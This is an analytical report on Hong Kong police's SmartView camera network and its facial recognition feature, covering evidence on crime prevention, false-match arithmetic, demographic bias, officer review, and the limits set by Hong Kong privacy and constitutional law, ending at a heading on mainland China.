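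The main review, *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019), combined the results of 76 evaluations that compared places with cameras to similar places without them. Crime fell by about 13% in the places with cameras relative to the others. The effect was largest in car parks, at about 37%, and was about 12% in residential areas. Cameras reduced property and drug crime but had no clear effect on violent crime. They worked better when staff actively watched the pictures and when the authorities combined them with other measures, such as better lighting.

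SmartView could prevent more crime than the average camera system because it is large and police can act on what it shows. But if cameras typically prevent around an eighth of crime, they are unlikely to explain most of a 72% fall in pickpocketing. The review also weakens the case that cameras caused the fall in street woundings, one of the few Hong Kong figures that seemed to show them working.

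The evidence on solving crimes is more encouraging. In *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, Ashby (2017) studied about 251,000 crimes on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. For nearly every type of crime, police were more likely to solve a case when they had useful footage. Some of those cases may have been easier to solve anyway, for instance because the victim knew exactly when and where the crime happened. Railways also have far more cameras than most streets.

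Street cameras in Dallas had a narrower effect. In *The effect of public surveillance cameras on crime clearance rates*, Jung and Wheeler (2023) found that the cameras helped police solve more crimes mainly in the immediate area, and that most of the improvement was in thefts. That fits the large share of thefts among SmartView's first 351 cases. The local effect also suggests that police need many cameras to cover a city, and that each one may help with only a few cases.

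### Does facial recognition add anything?

The count of 2,192 SmartView cases ended 16 days before facial recognition launched, so it provides almost no evidence of whether the technology solves or prevents crime. At most, the cases include a few arrests from the police's own tests. Noovo Info included the figures in its report on the launch, so readers could easily mistake them for results of facial recognition.

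*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) linked police use of facial recognition to lower rates of serious violence and homicide. The study covered 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. Because police departments adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could compare changes in cities that had it with changes in cities that did not. However, departments that bought facial recognition may also have been improving their investigations in other ways. American police have also mostly used it to identify a suspect from a photograph, whereas the Hong Kong police have described using it to find where a person went.

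A trial in London is closer to SmartView's real-time alerts. For six months from October 2025, police in Croydon used facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings. They made 173 arrests in 24 operations, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

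The operations led directly to the arrests, but it is much less certain that they caused the fall in crime. The police reported one arrest every 35 minutes, which implies that facial recognition was running for only about 100 hours in six months, or 2% of the time. It could still have reduced crime if the people arrested were frequent offenders, or if others stayed away because they didn't know when the cameras were on. A comparison with similar parts of London would help to separate the effect of the cameras from a general fall in crime.

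SmartView may have a larger effect because officers can search recordings from any hour and use alerts on many more cameras. To find out, the police would have to count the cases in which facial recognition provided the first lead separately from those in which officers only watched the footage.

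## How often could it point to the wrong person?

There is no known published figure for the accuracy of facial recognition on SmartView. In their February 2026 paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the police wrote that AI would let them search for people "in a speedier and more precise manner". In November, The Standard reported that the police aimed to find missing people "more accurately and quickly". Neither gives an error rate. In June 2026, the Hong Kong Police Force's SmartView page did not mention errors.

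The police tested the function before launching it, so they should have some idea of how often it was wrong. Because they refuse to discuss its limits, outsiders have to rely on arithmetic and tests of other systems to estimate its error rate.

### False matches and missed faces

The software can also fail to report the person police are looking for, which is called a missed face. A false match mainly harms the stranger it identifies, while a missed face can harm a lost person with dementia or a robber's next victim. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases missed faces.

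Testers measure two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of wanted people passing a camera that the software correctly reports. The false positive identification rate is the share of other passers-by that it reports by mistake. A claim that a system is "99% accurate" means little unless it gives both rates at the same threshold, because software that never reported anyone would make no false matches.

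Police can count false matches in everyday use, because officers discover many of them when they check an alert. But if a wanted person walks past a camera and the software doesn't flag them, nobody finds out. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to put volunteers on the wanted list, send them past the camera and count how many the software flags.

### How a small error rate can produce many alerts

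The average number of false alerts is easy to calculate:

false alerts = faces seen × wanted people × false match rate

Suppose cameras record one million faces a day, the police are looking for one person, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. That gives about 10 false alerts a day. If the police are looking for 100 people, it gives about 1,000. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

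| Faces a day | Wanted people | Comparisons | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.2 |

Searching fewer cameras for fewer people also makes each alert more likely to be correct. Suppose the one wanted person passes a camera once that day, and the software has an 80% chance of recognising them. The search of a million faces produces an average of 0.8 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so only about 7% of alerts are correct. If officers use the same software and threshold to search only the 20,000 faces near where the person was last seen, and the person is still there, the average is 0.8 correct alerts and 0.2 false ones, so 80% are correct.

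The police could instead raise the match threshold, but they would then miss more of the people they were looking for. To search a million faces a day for 100 people with only 10 false alerts, they would need a false match rate of one in 10 million.

Some people are also falsely matched more often than others. A man who closely resembles a fugitive could set off an alert at several cameras on his way to work, and again the next morning. It is unclear whether SmartView lets officers record that he is someone else so that the alerts stop.

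### What do independent tests show?

Good software can do much better than one false match in 100,000 comparisons. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Japanese company NEC's NeoFace software for British police. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the wanted list. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

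The number of false alerts rose in proportion to the length of the list, as the formula predicts. The false match rate works out at about one in 60 million comparisons, 600 times lower than the rate in the table. At that rate, searching a million faces a day for 100 people would produce fewer than two false alerts daily. The table therefore shows how errors multiply, but does not forecast how many there would be in Hong Kong.

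In March 2026 the laboratory published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of another company's software. The test used the same method and dataset as in 2023, so the two products can be compared. The laboratory designed the dataset to help reveal differences by ethnicity, age and gender.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests. In one, the software searches for a person among police mugshots of up to 12 million people, and the best programs are almost always right. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that such results are a poor guide to policing, because accuracy could fall when police search even larger populations and the test pictures do not represent the people police encounter.

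The objection about size is weaker in Hong Kong, whose whole population is smaller than the largest collection in that test. The difference in pictures matters more, because people stand still in good light and face the camera for a mugshot. NIST also tests photographs from border kiosks, where people often look away from the lens, and programs miss far more faces in those.

### Why are street cameras harder?

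Height is a problem because a camera on a lamppost films people from above. Suppose it hangs five metres up and a passer-by's face is 1.6 metres from the ground. When the person is three metres from the post, the camera looks down at an angle of almost 50 degrees and captures a lot of hair and forehead. At ten metres the angle is about 19 degrees, which is much better, but the face is smaller in the picture. If the camera has a wide view and its picture is 1,920 pixels across, the face is about 55 pixels wide at three metres and about 24 at ten.

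A zoom lens makes distant faces larger but covers less of the street. A camera the police installed to watch a whole junction may therefore be poorly suited to recognising anyone.

The light also changes through the day. Low sun behind a person can leave the face dark, and at night the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs anyone who is walking. Umbrellas, caps and surgical masks hide part of the face. In a crowd, people also block the camera's view of one another.

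If the police strictly follow their plan to choose cameras by height and lighting, they will avoid many errors but be able to use fewer of the network's cameras to find faces. Linked cameras could be better or worse. One above a mall entrance may show each face clearly under steady light, while one high in an atrium may show only the tops of heads.

Poor pictures often lead to missed faces rather than false matches. False matches become more likely when officers lower the threshold to make up for bad pictures, or when they search with a blurred frame of an unknown suspect, which may resemble many people about equally well.

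### What happened in London?

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition in the street and publish how many false alerts they get. They made 962 arrests with it in the year to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, reported 12 false alerts for calendar year 2025, which overlaps with that period, in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. A British Transport Police pilot at London railway stations produced one false alert and no matches, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

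| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 arrests |
| Met, 2025 | over 3 million | 12 | – |
| British Transport Police pilot, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | no correct alerts |

The Met's 10 false alerts come to about one in every 300,000 faces. The railway pilot had almost the same rate, about one in 330,000, though a single false alert is too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. That was the pilot's only alert, while the Met made 96 arrests for every false alert. Officers can't judge whether to believe an alert from a low rate per face alone, because the chance that an alert is right also depends on how many wanted people walk past.

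London's figures are the best evidence that police can use live facial recognition in a busy street with few false alerts, but they don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. The Met also often works from a van with temporary cameras that officers can position for a good view of faces, while most SmartView cameras are fixed in place.

If SmartView had the Met's false alert rate and a similar list of wanted people, 100 cameras that each recorded 10,000 faces a day would produce about three false alerts a day. All 11,000 cameras would produce about 370, though the police say they lack the computing power to run it on that many.

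### Are some people more likely to be matched wrongly?

In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, though several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. Some algorithms had no large differences between groups, and software has improved a great deal since then.

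This is another reason the name of SmartView's supplier matters. Software that works well on the city's Chinese majority could still do badly on its South Asian residents, or on the Filipino and Indonesian women who work in many of its homes. If a group makes up 8% of passers-by, and the software wrongly matches its members 10 times as often as everyone else, that group would account for about 47% of the false alerts. The overall error rate could still look low, because the software would rarely mismatch most people.

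In London, eight of the 10 people in the Met's false alerts were Black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The sample is small, but Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population. If they had made up the same share of passers-by and faced the same risk of a false alert as others, the chance of eight or more in 10 would be about four in a million.

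The share was probably higher where the Met used its cameras, and the mix of people on its wanted list also affects who gets matched. But even if half of passers-by were Black, the chance would be only about 5%. The Met may have used a different comparison, and its result does not prove that the software is biased. Still, describing the sample as "very small" is not enough to dismiss the imbalance.

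Error rates are also higher for older adults, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). This is a problem for the use that the police promote most, finding elderly people with dementia, because a missed face could leave someone lost overnight.

### Can officers catch the mistakes?

The police rely on officers to review every result before acting on it. Their review catches obvious errors, such as when a stranger is a head taller than the suspect or 30 years younger. It works less well on lookalikes, who are the people the software selects. Review cannot correct missed faces, because officers have no result to check.

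People are also worse at comparing strangers' faces than they tend to think. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to compare a photograph with a list of similar faces chosen by a system that screens passport applications. Participants made mistakes more than half the time when the photograph showed an adult. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better than both.

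Dobolyi and colleagues (2026) gave standard face recognition tests to nearly 4,000 people. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that their abilities varied enormously and that AI systems performed about as well as people with high ability. An ordinary person may therefore be no better than the software they are supposed to check. An officer can still catch errors if they make different mistakes from the software or know things that the picture doesn't show. The police could test officers' ability to recognize faces before choosing them to review SmartView's results.

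In London, officers spoke briefly to six of the 10 people in the false alerts and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. None of the false alerts led to an arrest. In the four cases without a stop, officers may have spotted the error on the screen or lost sight of the person.

Retrospective searches have led to worse mistakes. In the United States, police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. He spent 17 months in jail and took two years to clear his name, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. By March 2026, the country had at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind, mostly of Black people. That is few for a large country, but the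 count omits any cases where nobody discovered the error or disclosed the software's role.

Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that police can make the problem of a false match worse even when they follow the advice to investigate further. Wessler works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes police use of facial recognition, but the argument is sound. Suppose police are searching for a robber and the software finds a man who looks like him. Officers then show the victim the man's picture among photographs of people who resemble the robber less. The victim may well choose him, and officers will seem to have two pieces of evidence when both rest on the same resemblance.

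Better checks use evidence that has nothing to do with the face, such as a phone's location, a travel card record or stolen goods. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) also recommends that a second trained person compare the pictures and that police record the checks. SmartView could make some of this easier than it is with an ordinary photograph search, because officers can follow the person on other cameras to see whether he came from the crime scene. They could also use those cameras to check whether he was elsewhere at the time, if they look before the footage expires.

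### What would a wrongly matched person in Hong Kong find out?

People who are falsely matched often won't find out, because they have no reason to know about a match that an officer rejects on the screen. The police have not announced any duty to tell people about a match, even after an officer stops them because of one.

Hong Kong residents aged 15 or over must carry proof of identity, which would clear up some mistakes quickly. If the police are looking for someone whose name they know, a man wrongly matched to that person can show his identity card and leave. But if they only have a picture of an unknown robber, his card can't prove that he isn't the robber, and he may need an alibi for an afternoon weeks ago.

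Someone who suspects a false match could complain to the police or ask for their data. The police's SmartView page links to a form for requesting and correcting personal data, but it is unclear whether the form covers facial recognition data. Someone who was wrongly matched could also find it hard to request their picture if the police have filed it under the suspect's name. Hong Kong law allows the police to refuse some requests in criminal investigations.

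An arrested person has a better chance of learning about the match, especially if the case goes to court and the defence asks how officers found the defendant. But if the police present only the ordinary footage and a witness, the defence may not know to ask about the software.

People who are wrongly identified also have limited outside help. In October 2025 Eric Lai, a senior fellow at the Georgetown Center for Asian Law in Washington, said that independent watchdogs had not overseen the Hong Kong police effectively and that the city had no clear rules on how law enforcement uses AI, AFP reported. In London, a community worker whom the Met's system had wrongly identified knew that facial recognition was why officers had stopped him. He could at least challenge the Met in court, although he lost in April 2026, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance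 between security and liberty* (2026).

If Hong Kong officers also logged which matches turned out to be wrong, the force could publish a yearly total, as the Met does.

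## What limits does Hong Kong law set?

No known Hong Kong statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. The main limit is the Privacy Ordinance, a general data protection law from the 1990s. It binds the government, including the police, as well as shops, schools and landlords. Exemptions for security and crime free the police from only some of its rules.

Hong Kong's *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (consolidated text, October 2022) contains six data protection principles. Sections 57 and 58 provide exemptions for security and crime, respectively.

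| Principle | Main requirement | Can sections 57 and 58 lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | A lawful purpose, fair means and no excessive data | No, but the duty to inform people can lapse |
| 2. Accuracy and retention | Keep data accurate, and no longer than necessary | No |
| 3. Use | No new purpose without consent | Yes |
| 4. Security | Protect data against unauthorised access, loss or use | No |
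| 5. Openness | Let people find out what kinds of data an organisation holds and why | No |
| 6. Access | Let people see and correct their own data | Yes |

*Table 1*, a summary by the Privacy Commissioner's office (PCPD), also lists only principles 3 and 6 for these two exemptions. It leaves out an exception in principle 1. An organisation normally has to tell people why it is collecting their data, but not if that would be likely to defeat a purpose such as detecting crime.

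The police can rely on the exemptions only where following the principle would be likely to prejudice security or the fight against crime, so they cannot refuse every request for data just because they are the police.

The second principle matters most for the 180 days that the police may keep facial recognition data. The ordinance sets no number of days, so the police have to show that they need the data for that long. This is easy to show for a wanted person's movements, but it would be much harder for the templates of everyone who walked past a camera, if the police keep those, because almost none of these people will ever be suspects. The police could argue that nobody knows in advance which of them will be, but the same argument would justify keeping the data for five years.

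### Why the national security label matters

The two exemptions lift the same principles, but section 57 gives the government more control. The chief executive or the chief secretary, the city's two most senior officials, can sign a certificate that the security exemption applies, and a court has to accept the certificate as evidence. The same certificate can order the Privacy Commissioner, who must comply, not to investigate. Section 58 contains no such power, so the government can use a certificate to block an investigation into a search for the writer of a political slogan, if it falls under the security exemption, but not into a search for a burglar under section 58.

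"Security" in section 57 also includes keeping out people who have no right to enter or stay in Hong Kong, so the government could use the section for immigration cases.

The police's decision to add national security to SmartView's purposes also has a legal effect, because the third principle restricts only the use of data for new purposes. If national security is already a purpose when a camera records someone, the police can use the footage for it without consent or an exemption.

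The ordinance is less restrictive when police search for missing people. Section 63C lifts the duty to inform and the limit on new uses where they would hinder a rescue or the identification of someone in a life-threatening situation. A search for a lost person with dementia would often qualify.

### Is a stranger's face template personal data?

The ordinance has no special category for biometric data such as faces and fingerprints, so a face template gets the same protection as a phone number. The template counts as personal data if it relates to a living person and if it is reasonably practicable to work out, directly or indirectly, who that person is.

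A passer-by's facial template is probably personal data, although the police could argue that it is only a list of numbers without a name. It is used to tell one person from another, and officers with a photograph of a known person could find out whether the template belongs to that person. The case for treating it as personal data is stronger if the police also store a picture of the face.

A court ruling from 2000, *Eastweek Publisher v Privacy Commissioner*, poses a second hurdle. A magazine had photographed a woman in the street without her knowledge and mocked her clothes. The Court of Appeal held that the magazine had not collected her personal data, because it neither knew who she was nor wanted to know. In the court's view, collection means gathering information about a person the collector has identified or is trying to identify.

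That ruling fits ordinary street footage fairly well, since the police have no interest in most of the people in it, but it fits facial recognition badly. The software checks whether each face belongs to the wanted person, which looks like an attempt to identify everyone it scans, even though the answer is nearly always no. The police could reply that they are trying to identify only one robber. That argument would be stronger if the system deleted the other people's face templates at once instead of keeping them for later searches. No court is known to have decided the point.

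The Police Force Ordinance lets officers photograph people they arrest and generally requires the force to destroy the pictures if those people are never charged or are acquitted. No equivalent rule covers the facial templates of people who merely walked past a camera.

### Does a long wanted list need the commissioner's consent?

The Privacy Ordinance also restricts any "matching procedure". This is an automated comparison of data about at least ten people with data collected about them for a different purpose, where the result could be used against any of them. It normally needs the consent of the people concerned or of the commissioner. Before deciding, the commissioner must consider the public interest, the consequences for those people and whether there is a practicable alternative. Sections 57 and 58 provide no exemption from this rule.

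A search for one robber falls outside the definition because the police are looking for only one person. A live search for 300 wanted people comes closer to meeting it because the comparison is automatic, the list is long enough, and the result could be an arrest.

The police could reasonably reply that they collected both the wanted people's photographs and the street footage to detect crime, so the purposes are the same. They could also say that most passers-by are not on the list, so the two sets of data are mostly about different people. The first reply is weaker for linked cameras, whose owners may have installed them to manage crowds or traffic. The definition dates from a time when matching meant comparing two lists of names, for instance to find people claiming a benefit twice, and it's unclear how a court would apply it to faces. There is no report that the police asked for the commissioner's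 consent or that the commissioner thought they needed it.

### Does the 2025 guidance bind the police?

The PCPD's *Guidance on the Use of CCTV Surveillance* (2025) applies these principles to cameras. Before installing any, an organisation should define the problem, gather evidence that cameras would help, look for less intrusive alternatives and assess the effect on privacy. It should also consult the people affected where practicable. Facial recognition needs "strong justification".

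The police say they have done some of this, including a privacy impact assessment. There is no report that they consulted the public about facial recognition.

The guidance is advice, offered "for general reference only" according to its disclaimer. It isn't an approved code of practice, which the commissioner can issue under section 12 of the ordinance. Breaking an approved code is not an offence either, but if the code covers a point that somebody has to prove in court, proof that an organisation broke the code settles that point unless the organisation shows that it complied in another way.

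If the police used facial recognition without a strong justification, a complainant could not win by citing the guidance, but would have to show that the police broke the first principle by collecting excessive data or collecting it unfairly. The commissioner could make this easier by issuing a code on facial recognition, which needs consultation but no vote in the Legislative Council.

### Can a permanent link rely on the crime exemption?

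In the guidance's one example involving the police, officers investigating a crime ask a building's management for footage, and the management may hand it over under the crime exemption. The commissioner, Ada Chung, wrote in the PCPD's *Safeguarding Privacy in a Tech-Driven World* (2025), an article for the magazine *Hong Kong Lawyer*, that the exemption does not apply automatically just because the cameras are there to prevent crime. The owner of the footage has to consider, case by case, whether withholding it would be likely to prejudice an investigation.

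This is difficult to reconcile with linked cameras, because a mall's manager may not know about each search and so cannot consider it.

The mall's lawyers could avoid the problem by not relying on the exemption. If the mall tells visitors that it films them to prevent crime, sending the footage to the police could count as the same purpose or a directly related one, which the third principle allows. This argument is reasonable for a theft in the mall, but weaker when the police use the mall's cameras to follow somebody suspected of a crime on the other side of the city.

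It is unclear which of these two arguments the PCPD accepted when, according to the police, it found the mall links lawful.

### What can the commissioner do to the police?

The chief executive appoints the commissioner for five years, renewable once, and can dismiss the commissioner only for misbehaviour or inability to do the job, with the legislature's approval. In law the commissioner is not a servant of the government, though the government sets the commissioner's salary and provides money for the office.

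The commissioner may inspect the data systems of government departments, including the police. The mildest step is a compliance check, in which the office asks an organisation for information. If the office has reason to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation. If it finds a breach, the commissioner can serve an enforcement notice ordering the organisation to remedy it, which can include stopping a practice.

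Disobeying an enforcement notice is an offence, although breaking a data protection principle is not. A first conviction carries up to two years in prison and a fine of HK$50,000. If the police kept templates for too long, the usual result would be an order to delete them. The police could appeal within 14 days to the Administrative Appeals Board, a tribunal that reviews official decisions, and in most cases would not have to comply until the appeal ended.

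These powers have worked against government bodies. In 2017 the commissioner served an enforcement notice on the Registration and Electoral Office after it lost a laptop with data on about 3.8 million voters. But that office had no reason to invoke national security, and judging the loss of a laptop is much simpler than judging how many faces the police need to analyse.

The PCPD has said very little publicly about SmartView, though it has been active on cameras in general. It received 995 inquiries about them in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Standard's *Drone and CCTV use under scrutiny as privacy complaints grow in HK*, and Chung stressed necessity, proportionality and transparency on the radio.

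The office called facial images sensitive when it announced its check of the gates at Laguna City, 陳嘉明 reported. It had explained in older guidance on biometric data that people can't change their faces after a leak, and that someone could use the data to identify or impersonate them, according to a summary in the anoni.net community's article on the estate.

That guidance advises organisations to turn each picture into a template quickly, delete the picture and offer people another option, such as a smart card. Little of this suits a police search, because officers need the picture to check the software's result and a pedestrian can't choose to use a card instead. The PCPD may have good reasons to treat the police differently from a landlord, but it has not publicly explained how its standards apply to the police.

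### The constitutional right to privacy

Hong Kong also protects privacy in its constitutional law. Article 14 of the Hong Kong Bill of Rights, which the city enacted in 1991, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy. It repeats an article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 39 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution since 1997, keeps that treaty in force. Article 30 of the Basic Law protects the privacy of communications, such as letters and phone calls.

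When the government restricts a right of this kind, the courts usually apply the four-part test from the Court of Final Appeal's 2016 ruling in *Hysan Development v Town Planning Board*. The restriction must have a legitimate aim, be rationally connected to that aim, go no further than necessary, and strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the burden on individuals.

A court would very likely uphold a search for a robber on 20 cameras near the crime. The government would find it hardest to show that storing everyone's face templates is necessary, since the police could solve many of the same cases by searching ordinary footage while they still have it. A court might still give the police some leeway, as courts often do on public safety.

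Article 14's ban on "unlawful" interference raises a separate problem, because an interference needs a basis in law that people can find and understand. The police have a general statutory duty to prevent and detect crime, but the detailed rules on who may search for a face, and when, are in internal guidelines.

Two rulings suggest how judges might view police use of facial recognition. In 2006, in a case brought by the activists Leung Kwok-hung and Koo Sze-yiu, the courts held that the government needed a statute, not just an executive order by the chief executive, to authorise covert surveillance of communications. In 2020, in *Sham Wing Kan v Commissioner of Police*, the Court of Appeal allowed officers to search an arrested person's phone without a warrant, but only if the search was urgent and they could not reasonably get a warrant first. They also had to make a written record and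 normally give the person a copy.

Neither ruling decides the question for SmartView, because both concerned private communications, which have stronger protection than a face that anyone in the street can see. Still, in the 2006 case, Hong Kong judges refused to accept the government's internal rules in place of a law. The phone case is a useful comparison for the log of SmartView searches, which the police do not share.

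During the 2019 protests, the government banned face coverings at public meetings and processions, and the Court of Final Appeal upheld the ban in December 2020. Someone who covers their face at one of these events to avoid the cameras may be committing an offence.

### Does the law on covert surveillance apply?

After the 2006 ruling, the legislature passed the Interception of Communications and Surveillance Ordinance. The law requires officers to get a judge's approval to intercept a phone call or use the more intrusive kinds of covert surveillance, and a senior officer's approval for less intrusive kinds. An independent commissioner reviews how they use these powers. The PCPD's guidance on cameras refers to this law for covert police surveillance.

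Hong Kong's covert surveillance law almost certainly doesn't cover SmartView's cameras in the street. Surveillance counts as covert only if the police carry it out so that the person is unaware of it, and only where that person can reasonably expect privacy. Under the law, people can't reasonably expect privacy for anything they do in a public place. Private property that the public may enter also counts as a public place, so the same applies in malls, even those without a SmartView notice.

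Police therefore need a judge's approval to listen to a suspect's calls for a day, but only an inspector's approval to follow the same suspect's face across the city. The police wrote the rule that requires the inspector's approval, and they can change it.

There are two likely exceptions. The public place rule does not remove the protection of what people say, so using SmartView's microphones to record a suspect's conversation could require approval under this law. A lift lobby behind a locked door in a housing estate may not be a public place, so officers might also need approval to secretly watch a particular tenant through a linked camera there.

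Material from authorised covert surveillance is exempt from the whole Privacy Ordinance, not just two of its principles, but it is subject to the stricter surveillance law.

### What do the national security laws add?

The police can search for a face on SmartView without relying on the national security laws, which matter more for what happens when somebody objects.

The law that Beijing imposed in 2020 lets the chief executive, instead of a judge, approve the interception of communications and covert surveillance in national security cases. It set up a committee of senior officials to direct this work, and nobody can challenge the committee's decisions in court. The law also overrides any local law that conflicts with it, including the Privacy Ordinance. If the committee decided how the police should use SmartView, a judge probably could not review that decision.

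The same law created a central government national security office in Hong Kong. It provides for the office to share information with the city's authorities, and Hong Kong's courts and regulators have no jurisdiction over what the office does in its official duties. The Privacy Ordinance would cover the police if they gave the office a search result, but not what the office did with it. There is no report that the police have shared SmartView data in this way.

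The police can also help forces elsewhere in ordinary criminal cases. The ordinance defines crime to include offences under another place's law, if the data is used for legal or law enforcement cooperation with that place. The crime exemption can therefore cover conduct that is legal in Hong Kong, though such a provision is normal for a city that wants help catching fugitives.

The 2024 ordinance mainly created new offences and gave the police more power over people they have arrested, such as the power to detain them longer without charge. It has no rules on cameras in public places, but its new offences add to the acts for which the police could search for someone's face.

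### What can an ordinary passer-by do?

Suppose a nurse walks past a SmartView camera while police are using the software to look for a robber. The software analyses her face, finds no match and alerts nobody.

A notice near a Hong Kong Police Force camera should tell people that the camera is in operation. The first data protection principle requires the police to disclose more than that, including why they are collecting the data. The police could leave out details that would help criminals, but mentioning facial recognition would hardly help them, because the police have already announced it to the press.

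The fifth principle may help her more, because neither exemption applies to it. It requires the police to take all practicable steps to let people find out what kinds of personal data the police hold. The police arguably have a legal duty to say whether they keep the templates of people they are not looking for, because that is a question about kinds of data. Their answer would not reveal anything about any particular case.

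She can also ask the police for a copy of her own data, and they have 40 days to reply. They keep footage for only 31 days, so they will usually have deleted it by then. The ordinance lets an organisation continue its normal deletions after a request arrives, so the police could wait and then truthfully tell her that they have no recording. If they have kept her template or a picture of her face, they could still have it, because the limit for that data is 180 days.

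To find the pictures a woman has requested of herself, the police would need to know when and where they were taken, and perhaps have a photograph of her. They might have to search for her with facial recognition, even if she asked only because she dislikes the technology. They would also have to remove other people from any picture they gave her, or get those people's consent.

The police may refuse to answer if doing so would be likely to harm an investigation. If confirming that the data exists would do harm, they may refuse to do that too, and reply that they have no data whose existence they are required to disclose. The nurse could not tell whether they had nothing or had a file on her. This secrecy makes sense when a suspect wants to know whether the police are after him, but it is difficult to justify for someone who only walked past a camera. The nurse would have to persuade the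 commissioner or a court that it was unjustified in her case, without seeing the data.

A person who thinks the police have broken the rules can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, and can appeal to the Administrative Appeals Board if an investigation ends without an enforcement notice. But if the commissioner finds that an exemption applied and that explaining it would do harm, the complainant will learn only that there was no breach.

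She could also sue for compensation in the District Court, including for injured feelings. She would have to show that a breach caused her damage, and the police would have a defence if they had taken reasonable care. Such a claim is more realistic for someone whom officers stopped or arrested after a false match than for someone whose face the software analysed in a fraction of a second.

A complaint about an officer's conduct goes to a unit inside the police force. The Independent Police Complaints Council reviews that unit's work but cannot investigate cases itself.

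To challenge the system as a whole, a person would have to ask the High Court for a judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. Only this route could directly test facial recognition against the constitutional right to privacy. It is expensive, and the applicant would first need the court's permission. Applicants normally have three months, so a challenge to the 16 November launch would have to reach the court by mid-February 2027.

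## Do police in other places use facial recognition in the same way?

Police in many countries use facial recognition, as the Hong Kong police say, but the rules vary much more than the technology. Police in the European Union generally need permission from a judge or an independent authority to search for faces on live cameras, while police in mainland China largely supervise themselves. Hong Kong's legal position is closest to Britain's, where police also use facial recognition without a law written for it. But British police immediately delete the biometric data of people who don't match, and the British government plans to pass such a law.

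### What do the camera numbers compare?

In its first leaflet, the Hong Kong Police Force compared Hong Kong with the United Kingdom, which it said had 7.3 million cameras. Raymond Siu, then the police commissioner, used the same number in early 2024 and called cameras a "very common measure" overseas, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*. Neither the leaflet nor the article identifies who owns the British cameras.

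A rough check suggests that most of the 7.3 million cameras are private. In 2024 the public policy scholar Kris Hartley cited figures from the research firm Comparitech, which found 209 surveillance cameras per square mile in London. London covers about 607 square miles, so it would have roughly 127,000 cameras, or less than 2% of the 7.3 million, even though about 13% of the country's people live there. British authorities are very unlikely to have put so few of their cameras in the capital, so the larger total probably includes private cameras that Comparitech did not count.

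Hartley also estimated that Hong Kong had about 52,000 cameras, compared with the 2,000 in the leaflet. The police had counted only the cameras they were about to install. Many of the others probably belonged to the railway, housing estates and government departments, whose cameras the police are now linking to SmartView. Expanding SmartView to 60,000 cameras may therefore add far fewer than that to the city, and will mainly increase the number the police can search.

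SmartView's planned density of about 54 cameras per square kilometre is an average for all of Hong Kong. Only about a quarter of the territory is built up, and the rest is mostly hills and country parks. If nearly all the cameras are in the built-up part, the density there would be about 215 per square kilometre. Singapore's police have about 129 per square kilometre across the whole island, which has much less open country.

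The ranking is different when cameras are counted per person. Hong Kong would have eight SmartView cameras for every 1,000 people in 2028, while Singapore already has about 15 police cameras and Macao has between two and three. The Hong Kong police can fairly argue that their plan is modest compared with Singapore's network, though not compared with Macao's.

A network of 60,000 cameras would also be modest by mainland standards. Comparitech found an average of 1,994 cameras per square mile (about 770 per square kilometre) in 39 mainland cities, and nearly four times as many in Shenzhen, just across the border. Hong Kong would need about 850,000 cameras to match the mainland average, so 60,000 would be about 7% of that. Matching Shenzhen's density would take 3.2 million. In February 2026, an interviewer asked Police Commissioner Joe Chow whether Hong Kong wanted to match the dense networks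 of mainland cities, and he confirmed that such coverage was the target, according to The Standard. He was probably thinking of busy streets, not the hills, and the mainland figures are rough estimates.

Police with a large camera network don't necessarily search for faces often. London's police search often, mostly with a few vans, while a city with far more cameras might never use them for facial recognition.

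### Mainland China

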